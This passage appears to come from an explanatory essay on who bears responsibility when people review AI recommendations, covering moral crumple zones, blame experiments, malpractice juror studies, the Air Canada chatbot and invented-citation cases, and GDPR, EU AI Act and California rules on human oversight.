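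The lift is also an imperfect analogy for an AI assistant. The language model behind an assistant usually stays the same until its developer updates it, so the developer can test it before release. But nobody can test every request people will make of a general-purpose adviser, and the developer may never have tested one like the manager's.

One reply to Matthias is that people can be at fault for using a machine they know is unpredictable. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract on blame, cites philosophers who argue that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps in responsibility. The manager could not have predicted the wrong dose, but she knew she couldn't judge doses, and she could have sent the protocol to a specialist.

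Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) argues that AI creates too many responsible people. It builds on a well-known example in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of him to call it bad luck and drive on. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. When an autonomous lorry hits someone, this could apply to its engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users.

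Kiener's reply changes the question from who deserves blame for a harm to who must answer for it. The child's parents could hear a full explanation from six people and still find nobody to blame. But an explanation may be what they most need, and it may help the clinic prevent the next mistake. Kiener acknowledges that dealing with so many responsible people is difficult in practice, since each can point to the other five.

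### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In this case, blaming the person protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve opened to release pressure and then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The operators, surrounded by alarms, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

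Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about a recurring blockage in the pipes and chose to keep the reactor running.

Matthias fears that no one will be responsible, while Elish fears that the wrong person will be blamed. Both can happen in one case, because people who can't find anyone with enough control may blame whoever was closest. Putting a human reviewer in charge can therefore close Matthias's gap by making the reviewer Elish's crumple zone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with earlier technological disasters, gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a medicine the patient should not have. The nurse whose job is now to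 check the chatbot is blamed for missing the error.

An article on AIhub adds that such people do the corrective work that prevents most failures, and that the AI gets the credit for the reliability. If the clinic's doctor corrects five doses a week, patients see an assistant that rarely makes mistakes. The manager may then decide that the assistant no longer needs a doctor to check it.

The main limit of Elish's argument is that it rests on a few famous accidents, which can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020) found the reverse in an experiment, where participants shifted some of the blame from a person to the AI. They chatted with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers and made some conversations fail. In some conversations, the messaging app offered AI-written replies. When a conversation failed, participants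 held their partner less responsible if the app had offered these replies. However, nobody in the experiment had the job of supervising the AI, and a failed chat does much less harm than a wrong drug dose.

### Whom people blame

*In the loop, out of sync* is closer to the clinic's situation. In its two experiments, 780 people in total read about a hospital where AI software wrongly ranked a patient as low priority and the patient died. A nurse was either "in the loop" (the software needed her approval), "on the loop" (she could step in) or "out of the loop" (the software worked without her).

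Lay participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to approve each decision or could only step in, a difference to which lawyers and regulators give a lot of weight. Their ratings were very different when she was out of the loop, presumably because they blamed her much less.

The second experiment also varied how well the hospital had set up the software. When the set-up was good, the software responded to the considerations the staff would have found decisive, and at least one person understood what it could and couldn't do. When the set-up was bad, participants held the hospital's board and IT staff more responsible, although the quality of the set-up explained only about 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. They held the nurse no less responsible, which supports Elish's argument.

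A reviewer's own sense of responsibility may depend on how much choice she has. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They saw six possible actions each time, and an AI blocked none, two, four or five of them as unsafe. Participants could also reject every action. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

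Drone supervisors whom the AI left with only one available action felt less responsible than those with more options, and felt that they had known less and had less effect on the result. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. But the AI improved decisions significantly only when it left a single option, which was also when the drone was safest.

Participants rejected all the options in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this is because rejecting them all was a "pseudo-choice" that could not have saved the drone. A doctor who can either approve the protocol or leave the clinic without one is in a similar position, because refusing doesn't give the patients a better protocol.

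AI can also check the human's work, and the human still seems to suffer most of the loss of trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning a timetable with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser failed to notice that a course was invalid. The adviser then found the error in a rule book, asked an AI that found it, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Every student ended up with a valid timetable.

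After an error, students trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use that adviser again, even though somebody had corrected the error. They did not trust the AI more for catching it. Kim and colleagues conclude that people kept treating the human as the one responsible, but they inferred this from trust ratings and never asked about responsibility. The AI was also always right, which may have left little room for trust in it to rise. Trust in the adviser fell least when the AI gave automatic warnings, but that difference could be due to chance.

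If patients react the same way, a doctor whose AI visibly corrects her could lose their trust while giving them safer care. She would have a reason to hide the corrections or avoid using the AI.

### Jurors and doctors who disagree with an AI

In a malpractice case, jurors decide whether a doctor took reasonable care, and her disagreement with an AI can count against her. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality. They tended to blame the radiologist more if an AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says that missing an abnormality that an AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI.

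A later experiment by the same group suggests that jurors care about how the radiologist reached her conclusion. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain after an AI had flagged the scan. Nearly 75 per cent found that she had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 per cent if she had also read it before seeing the AI's result.

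The radiologist was wrong both times, so the second reading made no difference to the patient, but it showed the jurors that she had formed her own view. Research on diagnosis hasn't established that deciding first makes doctors more accurate, so a hospital might adopt the practice mainly for legal protection. It could also become a formality if radiologists glance at each scan just so the record shows two readings.

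Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says the risk of being wrong discourages radiologists from disagreeing with the AI. Suppose a radiologist is 98 per cent sure that a scan flagged by the AI is normal. If she orders another test whenever she is that sure, 49 of every 50 tests will find nothing. The patients bear the worry and much of the cost, while she avoids a lawsuit. The AI therefore has some real authority, even though the radiologist keeps the formal right to decide.

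Penn State also reports that jurors blamed radiologists less when they knew the AI's error rate. The clinic's older recall program, for example, is right about only one flag in six, and a jury that knew this would not think a doctor careless for overruling a flag. A doctor using a general-purpose assistant would probably have no such figure to show the jury.

Legal scholars have also worried about the opposite problem, that doctors who follow unusual AI advice will be more liable if it goes wrong. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

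Participants read about a physician who gave a cancer patient a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, either following an AI's advice or going against it. In each version, the patient then came to harm. Participants rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, whether other careful physicians could have made the same decision. The table regroups the average ratings by the dose the patient got.

| Dose given | AI recommended | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
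|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

For the same dose and the same harm, every group rated the physician as more reasonable when the AI had recommended that dose. The difference was statistically significant for both doses among US adults, for the standard dose among German adults, and for the nonstandard dose among German physicians. Being able to point to AI advice seems to protect a doctor somewhat as a colleague's second opinion does.

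The effects are small, however, at less than one point on a seven-point scale. Tacconelli and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. Participants in all these studies judged alone from a short description, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and experts argue about the AI and then discuss the case with one another. Most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury.

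A doctor who wants to avoid blame can still take these results as a reason to approve everything the assistant recommends, since she will then never have to explain why she overruled a correct recommendation. The laws on human review should push her the other way, so a useful test of each rule is whether a reviewer who approves everything would satisfy it. Approving all of this week's recommendations doesn't prove she was careless, since they may all have been right; what matters is whether she would have noticed a wrong one.

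### An airline, some lawyers and a consultancy

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, published on another page of the website, did not allow claims after the journey. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

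The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it leaves no responsibility gap, since the company that offers the advice is responsible for it. Having an employee approve every answer would not have helped the airline, because the airline still would not have taken reasonable care to ensure the answers were accurate.

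Courts have been equally strict with lawyers who cite cases that an AI invented. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and it supplied court decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them without checking them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, partly because they kept defending the citations after the other side questioned them.

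LoDuca was a reviewer who approved what he was given without checking it. Under US federal court rules, a lawyer's signature certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into what he is submitting, so LoDuca broke the rules by signing. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI for help. The problem has continued despite the penalty. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which courts had dealt with AI-invented material, though many involved people without a lawyer.

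The consultancy Deloitte had a similar problem in 2025 with a report for which the Australian government had agreed to pay about 440,000 Australian dollars. The report reviewed a computer system that helps penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent publications. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. No court ruled on the matter, so the repayment doesn't show what the law requires.

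The lawyers and the consultancy had plenty of control over the mistakes they answered for, so none of them was a moral crumple zone. A lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes, and a consultancy can check its own references. The doctor who checks the antibiotic protocol has a harder job, so a rule that treated her missed dose like an unchecked citation could be unfair.

Invented citations are also unusually easy to prove. If an assistant persuades a lawyer to use the weaker of two sound arguments, the client may lose the case without anyone finding a mistake. Experts who follow an AI's advice on such choices usually explain them without mentioning the AI, so the files may not show its role.

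### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

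In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it much harder for companies to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign every decision and claiming that a human made it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A person who could not get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, and argued that it merely supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

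The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The bank had formal authority over the loan, but the score largely determined the result, so the court attached the legal duties to the score.

The court had a practical reason for treating SCHUFA's score as a decision. If only the bank's decision had counted, applicants could have asked only the bank for an explanation, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to tell them.

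A bank employee who approves everything would therefore fail this test, and her record would be good evidence that the bank draws strongly on the score. In their guidance, European data protection authorities similarly require human review to be more than a token gesture, and say the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The ruling doesn't define how strong the influence has to be, and a high rate of agreement with a score doesn't necessarily show influence. For example, the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial made decisions that matched most of the risk assessment's recommendations even without seeing them. To measure a score's influence, a court would need to know what people would have decided without it.

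If the clinic were in the EU, the ruling would probably give the 134 applicants whom the assistant excluded a good argument that a machine alone had rejected them. A patient harmed by the antibiotic protocol would have a weaker argument, because the protocol is general advice and Article 22 covers decisions about individuals.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates human oversight directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for filtering job applications and for assessing whether people can repay a loan.

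Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It also requires that overseers be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on.

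If a reviewer approves everything, the developer would not be in breach of Article 14 as long as the system gave the reviewer a fair chance to do otherwise. A developer might try to meet the requirement on automation bias with an on-screen warning, but being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily help someone resist it.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The clinic could still comply on paper if it appointed a well-trained doctor who was free to reject anything but approved everything. But if it gave her two minutes for a check that takes ten, a regulator could argue that it had not given her the necessary support.

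Faas and colleagues argue that oversight based on pseudo-choices should not satisfy the AI Act. This is a sensible reading of a law that calls for effective oversight, but no court has settled the point. Spatola makes a related criticism of US proposals for government AI, arguing that policymakers often check whether a human can technically intervene but not whether she is in a position to use her judgement. He cites the legal scholars Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who think the usual legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a human formally controls.

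The Act is hard to apply to general-purpose assistants. A company that sells recruitment software knows its product is high-risk, but the developer of an assistant may not have intended it for hiring. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the developer's duties. A clinic that uses its ordinary assistant to filter job applicants might therefore take on duties it cannot meet, such as documenting how the system works.

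The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. Until the hiring rules apply, job applicants in the EU rejected by an AI system have to rely mainly on the GDPR and on employment and discrimination law.

### Firing by AI alone in California

California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions has the same problem as the word "solely" in the GDPR. If "only" means that no human took part, an employer can comply by having a manager click "approve" on every dismissal the software proposes. The worker would be no better off, and the manager would be the obvious person to blame for a wrongful dismissal. The ban protects workers only if a court or regulator looks at what the manager did, as the EU court looked at how lenders used SCHUFA's score.

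The state's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must comply with from January 2027, require more. They count a human as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves everything without opening the worker's file would fail that test, although an employer could hide this by having her open each file for a few seconds. An investigator could detect this by checking how long she spent on each case and whether she had ever rejected a dismissal that the file did not support.
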